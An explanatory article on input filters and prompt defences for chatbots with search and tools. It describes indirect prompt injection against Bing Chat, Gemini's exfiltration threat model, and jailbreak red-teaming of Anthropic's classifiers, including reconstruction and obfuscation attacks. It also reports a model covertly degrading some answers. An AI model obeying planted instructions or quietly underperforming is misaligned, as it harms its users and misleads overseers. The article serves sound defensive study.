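# Input filters and prompt-level defences in chatbots that search the web and use tools

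## How a chatbot with search and tools builds its input, and who can attack it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. An LLM-integrated application combines such a model with search, files, email or other tools, so that a chatbot can look up a web page, go through a user's inbox or change a calendar entry. These applications take in much text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, some of it from people who want to misuse the application. Since 2022, security researchers have used the term "prompt injection" for attacks that place hostile instructions in a model's input.

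Developers protect these chatbots with input filters and prompt-level defences. An input filter examines text before the model acts on it and lets it through, changes it, flags it or blocks it. A prompt-level defence changes the wording or layout of the model's input to try to make the model ignore planted instructions. The best-known example is spotlighting, which marks or re-encodes third-party text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Neither protection changes the model, so a developer can add them to a product that runs on another company's model. What they protect against depends on where they sit in the application and who is attacking.

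### One request from start to finish

When the user of an email assistant types "summarise my latest emails", part of the model's input already exists. The developer has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application places ahead of the user's message, such as what the assistant is for and what it must refuse. A list of tools goes with it, which might include one tool that fetches messages and another that sends them. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments, and that these definitions go into the system message in a syntax on which OpenAI trained the model. The definitions count as input, and OpenAI bills for them by the token (the word or word fragment that is the model's unit of text).

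Vendors use different names for these parts. In the message format of gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of openly released models, the "system" message holds settings such as reasoning effort, and the "developer" message is what most people call the system prompt.

The application adds the user's message after the system prompt. This is the first point where a filter can run, scanning what the user typed before the model receives it. In the email example, such a filter has nothing to detect, because the user's request is harmless even if an attack succeeds a moment later.

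The model cannot yet write a summary, because the emails are not in its input. It first outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names the fetching tool and supplies arguments such as the number of messages to return. The application's code, not the model, receives the call, runs the tool and collects the result. A second filter can therefore check, before the tool runs, whether the tool, the recipient and the data fit what the user wanted.

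The mailbox then returns the emails. These are retrieved content, which is third-party text that the application fetches and gives to the model. Anyone who knows the user's address can add to this content by sending an email. A third filter can scan the emails at this stage. Most prompt-level defences also act here, for example by putting markers around the emails or adding a warning next to them.

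The application then sends the model a second request containing the system prompt and tool definitions, the earlier conversation, the user's message, the tool call and the emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on attacks against the company's Gemini models, used test inputs with the same layout. Each contained system instructions with the available functions, a conversation of up to ten turns that included a private detail such as a passport number, a request such as summarising the last email or a meeting invitation, and the email or calendar event that the function call returned. In the email cases, the same input therefore contained a stranger's message, the user's private details and the description of a tool that can send mail.

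The model uses this combined input to generate either an answer or another tool call. A fourth filter can check an answer before it reaches the user. If the model makes another tool call, the application repeats the loop, and each pass can add more third-party text.

Commercial products divide the process in the same way. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four "intervention points": user input, tool call, tool response and output. The tool call and tool response points exist only for agents (models that work through a task by calling tools), and Microsoft still labels them a preview. For each risk, the developer chooses which points to scan and how the system responds to a detection. The only response available for an agent is blocking, but for a plain model the developer can choose to annotate instead. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool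 Guardrails*, part of the documentation for a Python agent framework, describes checks at the same four points with more possible responses: the developer's check can allow the text, block it, redact it, make the model retry, or hold a tool call for a person's approval.

A filter scans only the points where it is applied. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose violence filter covers only user input and output. The agent's configuration replaces the underlying model's, so tool calls and tool results go unscanned whatever the model's settings. A developer can therefore have filtering switched on and still not scan tool results, the only channel through which strangers' text arrives.

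### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

All the parts of the input reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database in a way that ensures they are never treated as commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent remedy. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and that operation doesn't separate commands from the material they apply to. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it. David C prefers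 to class the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can induce to misuse its privileges, and argues that no patch will fully fix this weakness.

Current models split their input into roles, with tags that show where the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own output and a tool result begin and end. Vendors train their models to give these roles different authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that assigns each instruction an authority level and settles conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the spec, gives the ranking as platform, developer, user, tool. It also quotes a rule that instructions inside tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text count as information, not orders. If asked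 to summarise a hostile email, a model that always followed this rule would do so without obeying the instructions in it.

Models do not always apply it, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation based on the models' internals. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in five different role tags in turn, then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of the text, to recognise the role. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then ran the probe on a conversation containing passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. The probe's score for identifying these passages as reasoning was 85% under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's tag.

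That conversation was a single case on one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across several models, where text that reads like a user's request still registered mainly as the user's even inside a tool result. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe showed the least confusion of roles and 70% where it showed the most. This evidence suggests that tags are one of several cues, and that the attacker controls some of the others, especially wording.

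Unlike the model, the application has a definite record of where the text came from, because its code fetched the email. It can therefore send only the email to a filter. Labels also help when a filter covers the whole prompt. Microsoft advises developers to mark which parts are system, user and assistant text, because its filters perform better when these parts are distinguished.

### How to count detections and successful attacks

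Many input filters are detectors. A detector gives each text a score for how likely it is to be an attack and compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that the developer or vendor sets. Text that scores above the threshold gets flagged. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{attacks flagged}}{\text{all attacks}} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs flagged}}{\text{all harmless inputs}}$$

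If a detector flags 90 of 100 hostile emails and 50 of 5,000 harmless ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. Lowering the detector's threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Detecting an attack is separate from deciding what to do about it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, the part of Foundry's filtering aimed at prompt injection, returns separate values for whether it detected an attack in a request and whether it filtered the text. A developer can set it to record attacks without filtering them.

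The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on the whole application, so a detector's true positive rate is not enough to calculate it. The model may ignore a planted instruction in an email that the detector missed, and an attack that the detector flagged may still succeed if the application only logs the flag. To account for this, Shi and colleagues count a success against a detector only when the attack worked and the detector missed it. They count an attack as working only if the model issues a valid function call that sends the private data to the attacker, not if it merely prints the text of such a call.

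The rate also depends on how the testers wrote the attacks. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attack in response to the particular defence. The same defence can look strong in a static test but weak against an adaptive attack, as Shi and colleagues repeatedly found, so a success rate needs to be reported with the type of test used.

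### The user as attacker

In direct prompt injection, the user deliberately enters the malicious input. The most common kind is the jailbreak, a prompt meant to make the model produce content its safety rules forbid. Other users try to extract the hidden system prompt, which may contain business rules or other material the developer wants to keep private. Microsoft sorts the attacks that Prompt Shields looks for in users' messages into four classes: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversation turns inside a single message, role-play, and encoded text.

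A user who attacks the chatbot sees every answer, can rephrase and try again at once, and doesn't need anyone else to act. But the developer knows that the hostile text will arrive in the user's messages, so a filter at the first point receives all of it, although it may be split over several turns.

The victims are the developer and anyone harmed by the forbidden output. The main difference from the second kind of attack is that the user's own data is not at risk.

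### The third party as attacker

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model retrieves, so that the model acts against its own user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier research had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application with retrieval takes in text from people who never use the application, and they compared processing that text to running a stranger's program.

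Their main target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show the chatbot in a sidebar, where it had access to the page the user was viewing. The researchers put instructions in an invisible part of pages stored on their own computer, then chatted with Bing Chat as an ordinary user would. In one session, the chatbot answered a question about the weather, then asked personal questions, which revealed that the user was a journalist. It later pressed the user to follow a link designed to steal the user's name. The model generated these tactics from planted text that told it only to persuade the user without arousing suspicion. In other sessions, Bing Chat promoted a fake gift card, summarised search results wrongly, left *The New York Times* out of its news summary, or denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

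To test harms that Bing Chat could not yet cause, they built mock applications with tools for search, email, an address book and a memory. A planted instruction in one email made the assistant forward the email to the user's contacts. Another instruction survived a restart because the assistant had saved it to memory and later read it back. They found that injection was also possible in GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, but it depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much less effective in larger programs.

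From these cases Greshake and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of harms under six headings:

- information gathering, such as the theft of personal data or chat sessions
- fraud, such as phishing
- intrusion, in which the attacker gains lasting or remote control of the model or access to connected systems
- malware, including planted text that spreads from one assistant to the next
- manipulated content, such as false summaries, hidden sources and undisclosed advertising
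- loss of availability, in which the assistant becomes slow or useless

They also separated attacks by how the text is delivered. An attacker can leave it where a search will find it, or send it directly to the victim, typically by email.

Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but followed such a prompt when it appeared on a web page. Microsoft had not disclosed its filters, so Greshake and colleagues inferred from this behaviour that Bing Chat seemed to filter the conversation with the user without considering external input. They concluded that retrieval had opened a path that the input filters of some systems at the time did not cover. Bing Chat also had an output filter, which deleted an answer that plainly broke the rules while the model was still writing it, but the model kept following the planted instructions in its next replies.

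The paper shows that the attack was possible and easy. The researchers report that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. However, the paper gives no success rates, and the researchers did not test the attack on pages on the open web, partly to avoid harming real users.

Later accounts describe similar harms in more detail. Microsoft, describing its own defences, puts exfiltration first, which means sending a user's private data to an attacker. The data can leave through a link the user clicks, an image the browser loads, or a tool that writes somewhere the attacker can look. Unintended actions come next, such as the assistant sending phishing messages to colleagues in the user's name. A web page may influence a model's answer without harming the user, and Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, a distinction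 that is useful when counting incidents.

A filter built for jailbreaks will often miss such attacks even when it scans the right text. Forwarding an email is not forbidden, and a request to forward one contains nothing violent or hateful; it is hostile only because of who wrote it. Shi and colleagues remark that a perfectly safe model, meaning one that never produces harmful content, could still obey injected instructions because they look perfectly legitimate.

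### The user who pastes hostile text

Greshake and colleagues also describe a case that falls between the other two. A web page can add instructions to text that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot along with a question. An attacker can also persuade people to try an amusing prompt in a language they cannot read. Either way, the hostile text arrives in the user's message, with the user's authority, although the user is the victim.

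Definitions based on the user's intent exclude this case from direct prompt injection, since the user did not mean to attack anything. It also fits the definition of indirect injection poorly, because the application fetched nothing. A record of where the text came from no longer helps a defence, because the application registers the words as the user's own. Microsoft's Prompt Shields partly account for this, because the shield against instructions hidden in documents scans user input as well as tool results. The shield against users' attacks scans only user input.

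### The threat model in the Gemini report

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, which security engineers write before they test a defence. Shi and colleagues give one for indirect prompt injection that closely matches the email example. A user regularly has Gemini summarise unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email with planted instructions. Gemini fetches the recent emails, including the attacker's, and if the attack works, Gemini makes a second function call that forwards private emails to the attacker.

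The model's output at that point is

$$y = M\big(\text{combine}(x_{\text{user}},\, d_{\text{priv}},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model and $x_{\text{user}}$ is the user's request, which the threat model assumes is harmless. The private data $d_{\text{priv}}$ may come from the earlier conversation or from the same retrieval as the attack. The attacker's planted text is $x_{\text{adv}}$, and "combine" is how the application joins everything into one input. The scoring function $\mathcal{A}(y, d_{\text{priv}})$ equals 1 if the attack succeeds, meaning that $y$ contains the function call the attacker wants, in the correct format and with the private data in it, and 0 otherwise.

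The attacker does not control the user's request but can manipulate outside data that the application may retrieve. The attacker may know what the user tends to ask, and roughly which functions the model might call and what kinds of data it might fetch. The private data itself is unknown, which is the whole reason for the attack. So the attacker has to write one text that will work across many possible secrets and requests:

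$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,d_{\text{priv}},\, x_{\text{user}}}\big[\mathcal{A}(y,\, d_{\text{priv}})\big]$$

The best planted text is the one with the highest average success across all the private data and user requests it might encounter. Attackers cannot compute that average because no outsider has the real distribution of users' secrets. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker designs the text using invented conversations and secrets instead, and they test it on other invented cases that were not used to design it. They consider two levels of access during the attacker's preparation. A black-box attacker sees only the model's final output, while a grey-box attacker also has, or can estimate, the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs.

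Shi and colleagues assume that the hostile email is always retrieved, and they test the model without the further safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products. Both assumptions favour the attacker. The formula covers only exfiltration through a function call. Shi and colleagues also tested other goals, such as unwanted payments, but a false summary of the kind that Greshake and colleagues got from Bing Chat would score zero under this formula. The formula also doesn't cover the pasted-text case, because the attacker's words are then inside $x_{\text{user}}$.

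The defences act on different parts of the formula. A filter on retrieved content works on $x_{\text{adv}}$ before the application joins it to the rest of the input. Spotlighting changes "combine". Training the model to resist attacks changes $M$, and a check on tool calls works on $y$. A jailbreak needs a different formula, in which $x_{\text{user}}$ is the hostile part.

### Which defence addresses which attacker

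Filters and prompt-level defences are what Microsoft calls probabilistic defences, which make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out. A deterministic defence is a design rule that blocks a given outcome every time, whatever the model does, such as never loading images from unknown servers. The table below omits deterministic defences. It includes the eight defences that Shi and colleagues tested, although three of them also examine the model's response and so act later than a strict input filter. In the table, "Addresses" describes what a defence is designed to do, not how well it works.

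| Defence | What it examines or changes | User who wants forbidden output or the system prompt | Third party who plants text in retrieved content | Third party whose text an innocent user pastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for harmful requests | The user's message | Addresses requests for forbidden output; mostly ignores attempts to get the system prompt | Ignores | Ignores, unless the pasted text itself calls for harmful content |
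| Detector for users' prompt attacks | The user's message | Addresses | Ignores | Addresses in part: it scans the pasted text, but for signs of a jailbreak |
| Detector for planted instructions | Tool results, and in Prompt Shields also user input | Ignores | Addresses | Addresses only where it also scans user input |
| Perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable | Retrieved content | Ignores | Addresses attacks that contain strings of odd tokens; ignores fluent ones | Ignores |
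| Paraphrasing by a second model | Retrieved content | Ignores | Addresses | Ignores |
| Spotlighting | Retrieved content, plus an instruction in the prompt | Ignores | Addresses | Ignores, unless the application handles pasted text as a document |
| Description and examples of attacks, placed before the retrieved content | The prompt | Ignores | Addresses | Addresses weakly: the pasted text looks like the user's own |
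| Warning not to reveal private data, placed after the retrieved content | The prompt | Ignores | Addresses exfiltration; ignores false summaries | Addresses exfiltration only |
| Self-reflection, in which the same model judges whether an attack took place | Retrieved content and the response | Ignores | Addresses | Ignores |
| Classifier that compares the response with the retrieved content | Retrieved content and the response | Ignores | Addresses | Ignores |
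| Classifier that compares the response with the user's request | The user's message and the response | Ignores: the response matches the request | Addresses | Ignores: the pasted instruction counts as part of the request |

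## Filters on what the user types

A filter on the user's message can use only the words of the request. Developers build these filters from lists of banned words, small classifiers trained on examples, or language models that apply a written policy. The later options in this list take more account of a message's meaning and generally need more computing time.

### Word lists and rules

The simplest filter compares the message with a list of banned words, or with patterns that describe a form of text, such as a long run of encoded characters. Its only output is whether something matched, and the application usually refuses the request if it did. Such a filter needs very little computation, and a developer can see exactly which word or pattern triggered it. But it doesn't take meaning into account. For example, a list that contains "kill" blocks a question about how to kill a frozen process,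 but lets through a threat that contains no banned words.

Rules are still useful as a first step in larger filters. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter whose rules find and decode encoded passages in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so that the next stage scores the decoded text. Other rules look for stock phrases common in jailbreaks. People with legitimate requests also use these phrases, so a match doesn't block the message and only adjusts the next stage's threshold.

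### Small text classifiers

A text classifier learns the difference between harmful and harmless messages from labelled examples. In Reflex-Guard, a language model with 33 million parameters, tiny by current standards, first turns the message into an embedding. This is a list of 384 numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier then converts the embedding into a probability of harm. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven types of classifier, including logistic regression, which uses the formula

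$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, and $w$ and $b$ are weights that the classifier learned from the examples. The application blocks the message if $p$ reaches the threshold, which is 0.25 by default.

In static tests that drew on 30,568 prompts, the filter had a true positive rate of 95.9% and took 37.6 milliseconds per message. One family of attacks scored so low that the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.03 to catch it. A developer can make that adjustment only for a known kind of attack.

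Several companies offer similar classification as a service, including OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. The application sends the text to the vendor, receives an assessment for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, and decides what to do. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the network adds a delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds. They also report that these services commonly block harmless text and miss jailbreaks that use role-play. Users' messages also leave the developer's systems, which can be a problem in fields such as healthcare.

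### Language models as judges

A larger language model can check a user's message against a policy written in ordinary sentences. Meta's Llama Guard (2023), an early example, is a Llama model fine-tuned (trained further) to judge both users' messages and chatbots' replies. It takes a list of harm categories and the conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" along with any categories the text violates. The application can then refuse the request or withhold the reply.

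Meta followed Llama Guard with Llama Guard 2 and a version of Llama Guard 3 that also judges images. Similar models include ShieldGemma, which Google built on its Gemma models, and WildGuard. Ahmed and colleagues put the true positive rate of the Llama Guard family at roughly 93% to 95%, with a delay of 255 to 400 milliseconds because every check runs a full language model.

A developer can also prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge instead of fine-tuning one. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three ways: with instructions alone, with a request to reason step by step, and with 32 worked examples. Classifiers fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than any of the prompted judges, added fewer refusals of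 ordinary requests and cost less to run.

### From a written constitution to training data

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that describes what the classifiers should block and allow. In the chemical weapons version, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without examples of permitted chemistry, a classifier tends to block the whole subject.

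Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data. They used a version of Claude without safety training to write requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to each. A second model removed any refusals. They then created more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known attack techniques and had it write new attacks, including some that take several turns. To reduce false alarms, they added harmless text from contractors.

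The method makes the classifiers easy to update. When a new threat appears, the developers edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. The classifiers became more robust with more training data, more ways of rewriting that data, and larger underlying models.

### The paired classifiers of 2025

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The input classifier examined the whole prompt before the model answered, and the application blocked the request if the score was too high. The output classifier examined only the reply. Because chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, this classifier had to give a new score after every token. Each score estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the application stopped the reply as soon as one passed the threshold. The training minimised

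$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the full reply of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 otherwise. The sum penalises the classifier for every wrong estimate it makes from the first $T'$ tokens. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from the language model it started as. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far, because an application that has stopped a reply cannot undo the decision.

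A user could ask the model to answer in a code that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt, so Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

One test measured what each part contributed by replaying a random sample of prompts from people who had attacked the system. With Claude's safety training alone, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

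### What the 2025 tests found

Those prompts came from a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks worried Anthropic most because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed help throughout.

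The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model typically gave. Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), they submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model, although nine answered more than six. The strongest reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to include many of the listed details.

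However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical as a product. The much lower refusal figure that Anthropic usually cites comes from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a change too small to be statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it was not the system that human testers attacked for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

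An update to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes a public trial that followed in February 2025. Anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the trial in total. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than it would be against a monitored product, because participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

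### Why judging the prompt and the reply separately left gaps

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing by Anthropic's researchers found two general kinds of attack that got past the paired classifiers: reconstruction and output obfuscation. In reconstruction, the user splits a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless separately, and the model puts them back together. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that only someone who has read the prompt can tell what it is about. Recognising either attack depends on connecting the prompt to the reply, but neither classifier examined both.

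These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. However, Cunningham and colleagues took the difference between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could find others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which examines the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, as the model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt. A request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and a disguised reply is easier to interpret next to the prompt that set up the disguise. The researchers needed no new training method,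 since their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the reply too.

An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the paired classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was roughly half that of the paired classifiers, although two cases are few to calculate a rate from. It also used about 50% more compute, because a larger model now checked the replies.

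### A cheap first stage and a costly second

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues first screened all traffic with a classifier about a third of the size. It passed about 10% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and only the larger one could block a conversation.

This arrangement is called a cascade. If the first stage flags a harmless question, the second stage checks and clears it, so the user normally notices nothing. The developer can therefore set the first stage to flag far more than a single filter could reasonably block. However, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the stronger classifier. With a newer second-stage model and other engineering improvements, the cascade cost less than a fifth as much to run as the exchange classifier.

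OpenAI has used a related design, in which a fast first classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a harmful exchange about biology, so ordinary biology questions don't need to go on to a later stage.

### What probes add

For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small first classifier with a probe, which reuses the internal activations that the model writing the reply has to compute for every token anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation.

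The probe is a weighted sum. At token $t$ it computes

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

where $\psi_t$ holds the activations from all the model's layers, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. A higher $z_t$ means that the exchange looks more harmful. During training, the researchers averaged the score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may start with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would count that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its score towards the middle. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each token's error a weight

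$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

in which $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which suits a system where a single alarm can cut off a reply.

For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In a static test on some 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a separate classifier that they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

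Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the same system, argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can shape the model's text more easily than its activations. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the attacker chooses the text's style, and the work on role confusion found that style also affects the activations.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic. For those exchanges, the application combines the scores of the probe and the separate classifier:

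$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

### The January 2026 results

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions, with the cost of the paired classifiers set at 100:

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
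| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in about 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive version, and about 29 times less than the paired classifiers. Anthropic estimates that, if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, the final system would use roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

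The 0.05% refusal rate is the approximate share of queries flagged in a shadow deployment, a trial in which the system processes real traffic without affecting users' answers. The trial ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The 87% drop Anthropic reports is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The researchers' own version of the paired classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic, and compared with that, the drop is closer to a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

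Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000, and found no universal jailbreak. The test counted an attack as universal only if it got answers to all eight target questions, each graded at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. One attack did meet the high-risk standard after 30 hours of work, so it must have got answers to six or seven of the eight. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and this attack would arguably meet that definition.

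The result also applies only to the people who took part. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but it had one case and the earlier systems had two and five, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the final system needs less computation is much firmer than the evidence that it is more robust.

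### Judging intent before any harm is visible

An input filter that works alone has to judge a request before the model replies, when it has the least information. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may both ask how to grow the same pathogen, in the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Capable attackers exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research. A filter that also examines the reply can at least check whether the model has written anything dangerous. A given filter that examines just the request can catch more attacks only by blocking more requests that are probably harmless.

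Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills. Although these classifiers examine replies as well as prompts, Anthropic deliberately has them block some requests it believes are harmless, so that a slightly successful jailbreak reaches only harmless material. It calls this a "safety margin". After Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often.

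Better training data can reduce the number of harmless requests that a filter blocks. When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked almost all biology requests. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that the application diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons, still trigger the classifier.

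When a filter flags a harmless request by mistake, diverting the request to another model harms the user less than refusing it. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the application normally sends a flagged request to a less capable Claude model and labels the answer with that model's name. If users turn this off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message and try again. A few kinds of request, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, get no answer at all. Fable 5 originally lowered the quality of its answers to requests for help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible.

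The classifiers on the Fable models check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and content from connected services. A harmless question can therefore trigger a block if the search results contain forbidden material.

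## Filters on web pages, emails and tool results

A planted instruction, such as a request to forward an email, may be harmless in content and hostile only because of who wrote it. A filter on retrieved content therefore has to judge who the text is addressed to and what it is meant to achieve.

Shi and colleagues had this problem when they used ShieldGemma, Google's classifier for harmful content, to look for injections in emails. They gave it a rule that a chatbot must follow only the user's instructions. It still flagged a large share of spam emails that contained no planted instructions, probably because spam resembles the harmful material that Google trained it to catch.

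Ordinary documents also often contain instructions, and an assistant often has to act on them. In an example from *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), an agent is changing a user's password, and the service replies to its request by asking for a code sent to the user's inbox. The agent has to fetch that code. Some models trained to resist injections failed at this kind of step. One stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had the tools to read the email itself. A filter that removed every instruction from tool results would cause the same failure.

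### What counts as an attack

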